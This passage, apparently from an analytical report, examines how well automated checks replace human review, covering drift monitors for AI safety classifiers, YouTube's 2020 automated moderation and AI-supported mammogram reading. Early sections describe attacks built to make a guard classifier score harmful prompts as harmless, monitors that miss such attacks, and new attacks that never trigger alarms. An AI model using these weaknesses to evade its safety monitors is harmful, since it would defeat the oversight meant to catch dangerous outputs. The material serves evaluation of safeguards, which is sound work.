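If 95% of the earlier scores are at or below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit set using traffic that had not changed.

Leong ran 800 tests on four classifiers to see whether a monitor could detect a change in traffic. Each test used 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a new source. The monitor raised an alarm in every test and passed 86.8% of them. It failed the rest because it raised the alarm before the change or also raised one on a matching stream that had no change. With the smaller window, it took about 40 prompts on average to raise the alarm.

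These results measure changes in scores, which are not necessarily losses of accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful, so the alarm often meant that the classifier was correctly scoring them higher. Leong also streamed attacks designed to make one classifier give harmful prompts low scores. The monitor on that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs because successful attacks looked like ordinary harmless traffic. Llama Guard, used as a second classifier, flagged 37 of 49 attacks that had fooled the first, but running it on all traffic adds the cost of another check.

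Rare attacks are also hard to detect from scores. In a simulation, the monitor raised an alarm in at least 80% of runs only once the new material reached 20% of traffic. A method that adds up small deviations over time needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts. At the hypothetical service, harmful exchanges make up 0.001% of traffic, so even a tenfold increase would leave them far below both levels.

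Monitoring each kind of harm separately may reveal changes that an overall measure misses. *DriftGuard* (2026) tested this on online comments from different periods. A measure of change across all comments stayed below its alarm level, but a measure limited to identity-related harm rose above its alarm level. Over the same period, the toxicity classifier became more likely to miss toxic comments.

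More sensitive monitoring can bring more false alarms. When Leong used harmless traffic from five sources, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The operator can correct this by setting the alarm threshold on similarly mixed traffic, but has to keep that traffic up to date.

To adapt after an alarm, Leong's system gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new traffic. It sets the weights with a small model trained to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated old from new perfectly, so it scored every old example as unlike the new traffic and all of them received the same minimum weight. The reweighting therefore did almost nothing, and the system showed no error message.

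Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers made the separation harder and restored the correction in the cases Leong tested. Leong measured coverage, the share of prompts whose true label is in the system's set of possible labels, against a target of 90%. On real jailbreaks, compression raised Llama Guard's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5%.

### Estimating errors

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, try to monitor accuracy more directly. They train probes on a guard model's activations to estimate the probability that each of its verdicts is wrong under the operator's policy. One probe estimates the probability of a miss for each "safe" verdict, and another estimates the probability of a false alarm for each "unsafe" verdict. If 1,000 prompts pass and their estimated error probabilities average 2%, the estimated number of misses is 20. In the constant-flags example,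 this estimate could rise while the number of flags stayed at 950.

The system can also reverse verdicts that are probably wrong. Across three guard models and two datasets, it caught 29% to 81% of the harmful items that the guards had let through. The share of harmless items blocked fell in three of the six combinations and rose by up to 7 percentage points in the others.

To test the alarm based on error estimates, Sandoval and Topcu gradually added ten kinds of harm that they had left out of the probes' training. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, when the new material had reached a median of 11.5% of traffic, but it also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no added harm. A simple comparison of scores, similar to Leong's, also detected the change in all 100 runs. It did so slightly later, at a median of 13.4%, but with no false alarms.

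The probes' main advantage is that an operator can repair them with a modest number of labels. In 79 of 100 cases, new labels brought the system back to within five points of its original recall and false positive rate. The median repair needed 600 labels, which would take 20 hours at two minutes each, although a language model supplied them in the study. But many of the repairs did little. Recall improved in only 44 of those 79 cases, and the median change was 1.4 points. Another 13 cases could not be repaired even with all the available labels and would have required retraining the guard itself.

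The estimates track accuracy only while the probes detect the guard's errors. If both the guard and its probe miss a new attack, the estimate does not change. Repairs can also weaken the alarm, because the system then treats the recent attacks as part of normal traffic. In two of the five attack sequences that Sandoval and Topcu ran, the final attack was new and never set off the alarm. Without an alarm, nobody collected labels, so nobody could tell how much harm had passed.

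Detecting a loss of recall requires labelled attacks, but very few if the loss is large. Suppose the operator in the constant-flags example tries 20 fresh attacks each month and investigates if the filter misses five or more. This test would raise a false alarm in about 0.3% of months if recall were still 95%, and would miss a fall to 50% in about 0.6% of months. Reliably detecting a decline as small as the one in *JailbreaksOverTime*, where the share of attacks missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, would take about 100 attacks. The attacks have to be independent and resemble what attackers currently use, and the operator has to look for them outside the filter's own flags, through red-teaming, user reports or the forums where people share jailbreaks.

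## YouTube in 2020: software in place of human reviewers

YouTube has people review a sample of the videos that viewers watched, which can reveal harm its filter didn't flag. It was already doing this in March 2020, when the pandemic sent many of its moderators home and its classifiers began removing videos without the usual human check. Software replaced human reviewers as it would after a budget cut, although the cause was a staff shortage. Wrongful removals rose sharply, while the share of views going to harmful videos barely changed.

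### What changed in March

YouTube's normal moderation was a cascade in which software flagged videos and more than 10,000 human moderators made the final decision, according to Tubefilter (2020), a news site about online video. In its August statement, *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube wrote that reviewers cleared "millions" of flagged videos every quarter. In the last quarter of 2019, it removed nearly 5.3 million videos that software had flagged first. If "millions" means at least 2 million, more than a quarter of the software's flags were wrong.

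In March YouTube announced that software would start removing some videos on its own, and warned that some of the removed videos would not have broken any rules. It promised not to penalize channels with strikes for these removals unless it was highly confident of a violation. Creators could still appeal to a person, though with delays. YouTube also kept some unreviewed videos out of search results and recommendations.

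YouTube explained in its August statement that it had chosen to "cast a wider net" and accept more wrongful removals. Limiting enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. For videos suspected of involving violent extremism or endangering children, YouTube accepted even lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

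YouTube therefore dropped the human check and began removing a broader range of videos at the same time, while the pandemic was changing what people uploaded and watched. Of the four measurements described earlier, it has only two, the old check in the old conditions and the new check in the new conditions. Nobody can work out from these how much of the difference came from substitution, transfer or interaction.

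### Removals and appeals

The 2019 and 2020 figures below come from YouTube's quarterly reports, as reported by Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*, Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), the news site MyJoyOnline and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The last row covers a much later quarter and comes from Google's *Transparency Report* as it appeared in March 2025.

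| Quarter | Removals | Appeals | Reinstatements | Appeals that succeeded | Reinstatements as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5,887,021 | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% | 0.4% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| April–June 2020 | 11,401,696 | 325,439 | 161,000 | 49% | 1.4% |
| Later quarter | 9,456,987 | 482,453 | 72,301 | 15% | 0.8% |

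The first row is approximate because Google later revised its appeals totals and the reinstatements for that quarter, according to its log of corrections, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

YouTube said it removed more than twice as many videos in spring 2020 as in the previous quarter, although the published totals show 1.87 times as many. The spring 2020 total was only 27% higher than in the same quarter of 2019, when YouTube removed almost 9 million videos. Removals evidently varied a lot before the pandemic too, so automation may not explain the whole increase.

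The appeals are stronger evidence of a loss in accuracy. Between the first and second quarters of 2020, appeals rose by about 159,000 and reinstatements by about 120,000. If the appeals YouTube would have received anyway succeeded at the first-quarter rate, about three quarters of the additional ones succeeded. The quarterly counts don't cover exactly the same videos, because creators have 30 days to appeal and YouTube may remove a video in one quarter and reinstate it in a later one.

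The total number of wrong removals is much harder to estimate. The 161,000 reinstatements set a rough minimum of 1.4%. The total was surely below 5.6 million, or half of all removals, which is the figure if unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones. People who know they posted spam have little reason to appeal, and 3.2 million of the removals were for spam, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). An estimate between these two figures comes from the number of flagged videos that reviewers normally cleared. If the software had removed all of those videos, at least 2 million of the quarter's removals, or 18%, would have been wrong. The true figure could be lower, because YouTube still had some reviewers, or higher, because it was removing videos more broadly.

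Many creators with a good case probably never appealed. A removal without a strike does little damage to a channel, and 42% of the removed videos had no views. Appeals also need people to review them. YouTube assigned extra staff to this, but EFF, a digital-rights group that examined Facebook's figures for 2020, argued that low numbers of restored posts meant much more wrongly removed content had stayed deleted. A platform that made appeals slower or more difficult could therefore report fewer errors even if it wrongly removed just as much content.

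These rates are hard to compare over time. In the later quarter, creators appealed about 5% of removals, compared with 3% in spring 2020, but only 15% of the appeals succeeded. The software may have become more accurate, or more people with weak cases may have appealed.

### Harm that stayed online

Nobody appeals against a video that YouTube has left up, so appeals can't be used to measure how many violations it misses. For that, YouTube uses the "violative view rate", the share of all views that go to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains that sampling helps the company see more fully which violations its systems may be missing. This measurement still relies on human reviewers, even when software does the filtering.

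*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how the sampling works. A classifier scores videos for risk, and YouTube divides them into four bands by score, plus a fifth group for unscored videos. Every day it draws thousands of views at random from these groups, taking more than a proportional share from the riskier ones, and trained reviewers judge the sampled videos. YouTube then weights the groups by their true share of views. In Barnett's example, with 4,000 views a day and a true violative view rate of 0.2%, the daily estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 views to be as precise.

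This is practical for YouTube because violations are fairly common among the videos people watch. At a rate of 0.2%, a reviewer sampling views at random would find one violation in every 500 views, compared with one miss in about 500,000 unflagged exchanges at the hypothetical AI service.

According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the share of views that went to videos breaking YouTube's rules was 0.16–0.18% in the last quarter of 2019 and 0.17–0.20% in the first quarter of 2020. It was 0.18–0.21% in the second quarter, when software made many decisions alone, then 0.15–0.17% in the third and 0.16–0.18% in the fourth. The second-quarter rise is within the margin of error. The 5.3 million extra removals therefore produced no measurable fall in viewers' exposure to harmful videos.

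It could still have had an effect, because the rate depends on how much harmful material people upload as well as on how much YouTube misses. Suppose that, without moderation, harmful videos would draw 1,000 of every 100,000 views, and that moderation prevents 80% of those views. The rate is then 0.2%. If harmful uploads rise by half and moderation prevents 87%, the rate is still about 0.2%, even though moderation has improved. The published rate also combines all kinds of violation except spam, so fewer views of extremist videos could have offset more views of something else. Keeping unreviewed videos out of recommendations should also have lowered the rate, regardless of what the classifiers missed.

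The extra removals weren't necessarily fast, either. At the end of 2019, 65% of the removed videos that software had flagged first had no views, and these alone made up about 58% of all removals. In the second quarter of 2020, only 42% of all removed videos had no views. Broader flagging may have caught many older videos that already had most of the views they would ever get.

Facebook's experience gives some idea of what might have happened if YouTube had chosen to err on the side of removing less. Facebook had also sent moderators home, and in March its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that review "may be a little less effective" for a while (Michigan Public, 2020). Weiss (2020), citing the news site Protocol, wrote that Facebook apparently chose to err on the side of removing less. Removals for child sexual abuse fell by almost half that spring, and removals of content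 about suicide fell by 79%. People are unlikely to have posted that much less of either, so much more of it probably stayed online. YouTube's roughly steady view rate looks better beside those numbers, though the two platforms differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

The reliability of the view rate depends on the reviewers. Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, judged the sampling method sound and thought reviewers were unlikely to make frequent mistakes. But Google commissioned and paid for his assessment, and he did not examine the quality of the reviewers' decisions, the classifier or the underlying data. When YouTube first published the rate in April 2021, a product director declined to commit to an external audit, according to Reuters' *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time*.

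In September 2020 YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers and conceded that the software had been less precise than people, Tubefilter reported. YouTube had said in August that it was assigning returning staff to the areas where they would have the most impact. The view rate fell that summer by more than the margin of error, but YouTube was also improving its software, so the fall can't be attributed entirely to the returning reviewers. Removals remained high, at nearly 9.6 million in the first quarter of 2021.

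### TikTok and Meta since 2025

More recent cuts to human review were not prompted by an emergency. In July 2026 TikTok announced plans to cut about 300 content moderation jobs in Ireland, after more than 400 moderation staff had left its London offices the year before. It also promised hundreds of new specialised jobs in Dublin (Moise, 2026, *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical*). In August it cut another 250 jobs in the United States and said it would close its Nashville office in October (Begeek, 2026, *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis*).

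TikTok's explanations for its job cuts vary. In *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, Lo quotes TikTok as saying of the July cuts that it was centralising its staff in a few hubs, and notes that the company did not attribute them to automated moderation. For the American cuts, 92Q's *DMV LOCAL RECAP* reports that company officials said AI would play a larger role in detecting violations.

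The figures TikTok offers in support are shares of removed content, not error rates. According to Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare*, automated systems found and removed 97% of the content TikTok took down from January to April 2026, and 99% of what they removed was gone before any user reported it. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 harmful videos, of which software removes 485 and people remove 15. Software accounts for 97% of removals, but half of the harmful videos are still online. If the platform then dismissed its remaining moderators, software's share would rise to 100% even if it removed no more videos than before.

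Moderators told The Independent, which Capital also cites, that the software mistakes hand gestures for guns and stains on walls for blood. It also has trouble with users who combine emojis in the comments to get round the rules. These first-hand accounts describe real errors but don't establish how often they occur. Other criticisms are predictions. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee in Britain's House of Commons, warned that the cuts could put users at real risk, and critics in the United States expect more inconsistent decisions. Some of the dismissed moderators are contesting the move, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026).

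In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated that one or two of every ten removals it had made in the previous month might have been mistakes. It responded by restricting automated scanning to severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and waiting for user reports before acting on milder ones. In 2020 YouTube had instead accepted more wrongful removals in order to catch more harmful content.

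Meta also moved to automate a different kind of human review, in which staff assess whether a planned product change could endanger users or their privacy. NPR reported in May 2025, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to have software handle up to 90% of these assessments soon. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones. Former employees feared that risky changes would get less scrutiny. Nobody has published a comparison of the problems that software and staff each miss.

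### What counts as an error rate in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The act does not give a formula, and the reported error rate can depend more on the formula a platform chooses than on its software. Using YouTube's figures for spring 2020, a platform could divide reinstatements by removals and report an error rate of 1.4%, or divide them by appeals and report 49%. If it had people recheck a random sample of removals, it would get a third figure, which would include mistakes that nobody appealed.

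All three measures count only wrongful removals, so a platform could improve them by removing only the most obvious violations and leaving the rest online. To detect this, a regulator would also need human-graded samples of what users watched before and after the change.

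## Breast screening: software in place of a second reader

A video platform can find out how much harm it missed only by paying people to look for it. Breast screening programs get some of this information anyway, because a cancer that radiologists overlook often grows until a doctor diagnoses it and a registry records it. Researchers can link those records to earlier mammograms, the X-ray images used in screening, and count the cancers missed by both the usual way of reading mammograms and cheaper ways.

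Double reading is usual in most of Europe, while American clinics mostly use one reader. In double reading, two radiologists examine each mammogram independently, and if they disagree, a discussion or a third radiologist settles whether to call the woman back for more tests. Among 805,206 women screened this way, at least one reader wanted to call back 6.2%, and settling the disagreements cut this to 4.1%. The second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers, or 9%. Double reading therefore finds more cancers, but many programmes don't have enough radiologists to read each mammogram twice.

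In breast screening, "recall" means calling a woman back, so the share of cancers found, which other fields also call recall, is called sensitivity. Specificity is the share of women without cancer who are not called back.

### Interval cancers as a count of misses

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. In the Netherlands, screening finds about 6,300 cancers a year, and doctors diagnose another 2,200 within two years of a negative result (Gommers, 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*). About one cancer in four therefore goes undetected at screening.

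Not all of these are reading errors, because some tumours grow after the screening and others are hidden behind overlapping tissue. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in 37 (31%) but none in the other 82. The count of interval cancers also leaves out some real errors, because a slow-growing cancer that a reader overlooked may be found only at the next screening, or never.

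These flaws matter less in a randomised comparison of two reading methods. Cancers that nobody could have seen should be about equally common in both groups, so they add noise but don't favour either method. Comparing sensitivity between studies is riskier, because longer follow-up finds more missed cancers and so lowers the measured sensitivity of the same readers. The American studies below followed women for at most a year, while European studies often follow them for two years, until the next screening.

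### One reader with a computer in England

The older software, called computer-aided detection, marks suspicious spots on a mammogram and leaves the decision to the radiologist. It looked useful in laboratory tests. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women who later developed interval cancers. With the software, the radiologists spotted 42.1% of these cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also called back 23.9% of women instead of 16.9%. A quarter of the mammograms came from women with cancer, compared with less than 1% in ordinary screening.

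*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the results of CADET II, a trial of the software in real screening at three English centres. Researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with the software, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Among the 28,204 women whose mammograms were read both ways, double reading found 199 of 227 cancers and single reading with the software found 198. Single reading with the software led to 3.9% of these women being called back, compared with 3.4% for double reading, a difference of about 140 women.

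Each method found some cancers that the other missed. *Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading*, a follow-up analysis, reports that 170 cancers were found by both methods. That leaves 29 found only by double reading and 28 found only by the single reader.

The total of 227 includes only cancers that at least one method found. It omits any that both missed, so both sensitivities are too high. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, also point out that the half-point difference in sensitivity has a 95% confidence interval from 7.4 points worse for the single reader to 6.6 points better. A loss of 7.4 points would cancel most of what a second reader contributes. Azavedo and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to say that the cheaper method was as good.

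A cost study based on the trial had been less cautious. Because CADET II had found no significant difference in detection, *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* treated the two methods as equally effective in its main analysis and compared only their costs, though it explored the uncertainty separately.

### The software in American clinics

The American regulator approved computer-aided detection in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payments for it in 2002. By 2008, the software was used on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. American clinics usually already had only one person reading each mammogram, so the software added an expense without replacing a reader.

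In 2007, Fenton, Taplin and colleagues published a study of 222,135 women who had 429,345 mammograms at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted the software during that time. After they did, the share of women called back rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and biopsies rose by a fifth, but the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points, but only 156 women with cancer had been screened with the software, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

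In 2011 Fenton, Abraham and colleagues extended the work to more than 1.6 million mammograms, and the harm looked much smaller. According to NEJM Clinician, at the clinics that adopted the software, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, the share of women called back rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change.

Both studies used film, but Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software to 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists. They found no improvement on any measure. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience with it doesn't explain the result.

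| Study and method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Women called back |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADET II, two readers | 87.7% | 97.4% | 3.4% |
| CADET II, one reader with software | 87.2% | 96.9% | 3.9% |
| Seven American clinics, before software | 80.4% | 90.2% | 10.1% |
| Seven American clinics, after software | 84.0% | 87.2% | 13.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues, without software | 87.3% | 91.4% | 9.1% |
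| Lehman and colleagues, with software | 85.3% | 91.6% | 8.7% |

Lehman and colleagues also found that, among 107 radiologists who sometimes used the software and sometimes didn't, sensitivity was 89.6% without it and 83.3% with it. They urge caution because this is a subgroup and clinics may have used the software on harder cases. But a drop is plausible, since an earlier experiment had found that radiologists were less likely to act on some visible lesions when the software left them unmarked.

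False marks are the other problem. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if the software helped find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, an optimistic assumption, the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. In the laboratory set, one woman in four had cancer, so a mark was far more likely to indicate a real cancer.

### Why the English and American results differ

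CADET II compared one reader using software with two readers, while the American studies compared one reader using software with one reader alone. Software that doesn't improve on one reader alone could match two readers only if the second reader adds nothing either, and in the large set of double readings above, the second reader added 9% of the cancers. So either the software helped the English readers more than the American ones, or CADET II missed a real loss, which its wide confidence interval allows.

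There are good reasons why the software might have helped the English readers more. Every reader in CADET II had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, and Azavedo and colleagues doubt that the results apply to ordinary readers. At the seven American clinics that adopted the software, radiologists who read more than 2,000 a year interpreted about half of the mammograms. American radiologists also call back far more women, partly because they fear being sued over a missed cancer. Incentives differed too, because American insurers paid clinics for running the software whether or not it found anything. Lehman and colleagues put the cost at more than $400 million a year.

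This resembles the way the effects of social programmes shrink when ordinary staff take over from a trial's staff. The studies can't show how large the loss is, because none of them compared one reader using software with two readers in routine practice. They do show that a good result with expert readers can't be assumed to carry over to clinics with different readers and habits.

### The Swedish trial

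Newer software scores the whole mammogram for cancer risk, so a screening programme can use it to decide which mammograms need a second reader. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. After exclusions, the AI-supported group had 53,043 women and the double-reading group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

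*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, reports that AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If that means 44% fewer readings, about 12% of the mammograms in the AI group had a second reader. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

This is a cascade, but a more cautious one than most that guard AI models. A low score from the software removes only the second reader, and a radiologist still looks at every mammogram. In GuardChain, by contrast, a prompt got no further check if the cheap classifier passed it with high confidence.

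### Fixing the acceptable loss in advance

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading leads to more interval cancers. The researchers used a non-inferiority test, choosing before the trial the largest loss they would accept, called the margin. The cheaper method passes only if the confidence interval for the result excludes any greater loss. In MASAI the margin was 20%, so the upper limit of the confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval-cancer rates had to be below 1.20.

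For two groups of equal size with *a* and *b* interval cancers, the 95% limits are roughly

ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI support (82 cases) and 1.76 per 1,000 with double reading (93 cases). In the table, this result appears between two invented trials.

| Trial | Interval cancers, cheaper method | Interval cancers, standard method | Ratio | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Passes at 20%? |
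|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, a tenth of MASAI's size | 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.40–2.52 | No | No |
| MASAI | 82 | 93 | 0.88 | 0.65–1.18 | No | Yes |
| Invented, over 20 times MASAI's size | 2,200 | 2,000 | 1.10 | 1.04–1.17 | Yes, worse | Yes |

The small trial finds no difference, yet the cheaper method could be leading to two and a half times as many interval cancers. A trial can easily find "no significant difference" by testing too few people, whereas a non-inferiority test is harder for small trials to pass. However, as the last row shows, a method can be clearly worse and still pass the non-inferiority test if the loss is smaller than the margin.

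### How much the result proves

MASAI passed narrowly. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 1.21, and the trial would have failed. It would also have failed with 93 in each group, so a trial of this size could pass only if the AI group had fewer interval cancers than the other group, as it did. For a tie to pass, each group would need about 230 interval cancers, or around 130,000 women at the Swedish rate.

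The margin is also fairly generous. A 20% rise would be 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. Double reading found 5.0 cancers per 1,000. If 9% of those depend on the second reader, as in the large set of double readings, a single reader without software would miss about 0.45 per 1,000. Those cancers tend to be small and of lower grade. If fewer than four in five of them were diagnosed before the next screening, a single reader without software could pass a big enough trial.

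The detection figures make the case for MASAI much stronger than the non-inferiority test does alone. Screening with the software found 29% more cancers, when it should have found fewer if the software had been missing them.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but part of this gain depends on which cancers are counted. The published rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, while that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. With random assignment, the double-reading group should have had about as many cancers, so some 60 of them probably remained undetected after two years. Such cancers count toward sensitivity only in the AI group, where screening found them. Some will be found at the next screening, which would mean that the software detected such cancers early. Others might never have caused symptoms, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment.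 The position paper treats the additional cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kristina Lång, the senior researcher, said in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that further studies of later screening rounds would help to show the long-term benefits and risks.

News coverage claimed more than the data support. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI support reduces diagnoses in the following years by 12%, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The claim about aggressive cancers is based on counts that Gommers and colleagues present only as descriptive. The largest gap was in the faster-growing types, 43 cases with AI support against 59 without. If the two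 methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

### Routine programmes since 2025

MASAI ran inside an ordinary national screening programme, so the gap between pilot and routine use that weakened CADET II is much smaller here. But it covers only one region of Sweden and one version of the software.

The position paper cites two studies from other programmes that also found improvements. In one, detection rose by 17%, false positives fell by 32% and the reading workload fell by 34%. In the other, detection rose by 18%, and women who were called back were 20% more likely to have cancer. Neither study used random assignment, so radiologists may have used the software on different kinds of cases, or the women may have differed in risk.

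Programmes also use the software in different ways, so not all of their results show whether it can replace a reader. The German programme studied in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) requires two radiologists for every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes studies that add the software to two human readers. A good result with two human readers still in place shows that the software can help radiologists, but not that a programme can do without one of them.

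The software has meanwhile changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) compares two versions on past mammograms from Norway. The older one has the same version number, 1.7, as the software in MASAI and is apparently the same product. It gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. A test on only the cancers found at screening would therefore have shown a clear improvement. A safety filter's developer could be misled in the same way if the test set contains only attacks that an earlier filter caught.

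Measuring real outcomes can take years. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026. By then there was a newer version of the software to evaluate.

### Tumours do not adapt

Before replacing a classifier, developers of AI safeguards could run a non-inferiority test, setting the largest acceptable rise in misses and then trying both versions on fresh attacks. If the two classifiers perform equally well and are tested on separate samples, a 20% margin again requires about 230 misses from each, whereas paid attackers found only one high-risk way through Anthropic's final system. Testing both classifiers on the same attacks, as CADET II did with mammograms, would require fewer misses if both mostly miss the same attacks.

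A passing result for a safety classifier would also become outdated sooner than MASAI's. Attackers can learn which prompts get the lighter check, and then the measured miss rate no longer applies. Tumours don't change in response to how mammograms are read, so MASAI's result should hold until the software, the radiologists or the women being screened change.

The biggest difference is that a missed cancer is easier to discover later than a missed harmful exchange. A woman with an overlooked cancer has good reason to see a doctor, and the diagnosis goes into a registry. People who get dangerous help from an AI model are unlikely to report it, and the help may never lead to an act that anyone could trace back to the conversation. A large service would have enough misses to study if anyone could identify them. Even with its better classifier, the hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges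 a day misses five harmful ones daily, so in under three weeks it would match the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's double-reading group.
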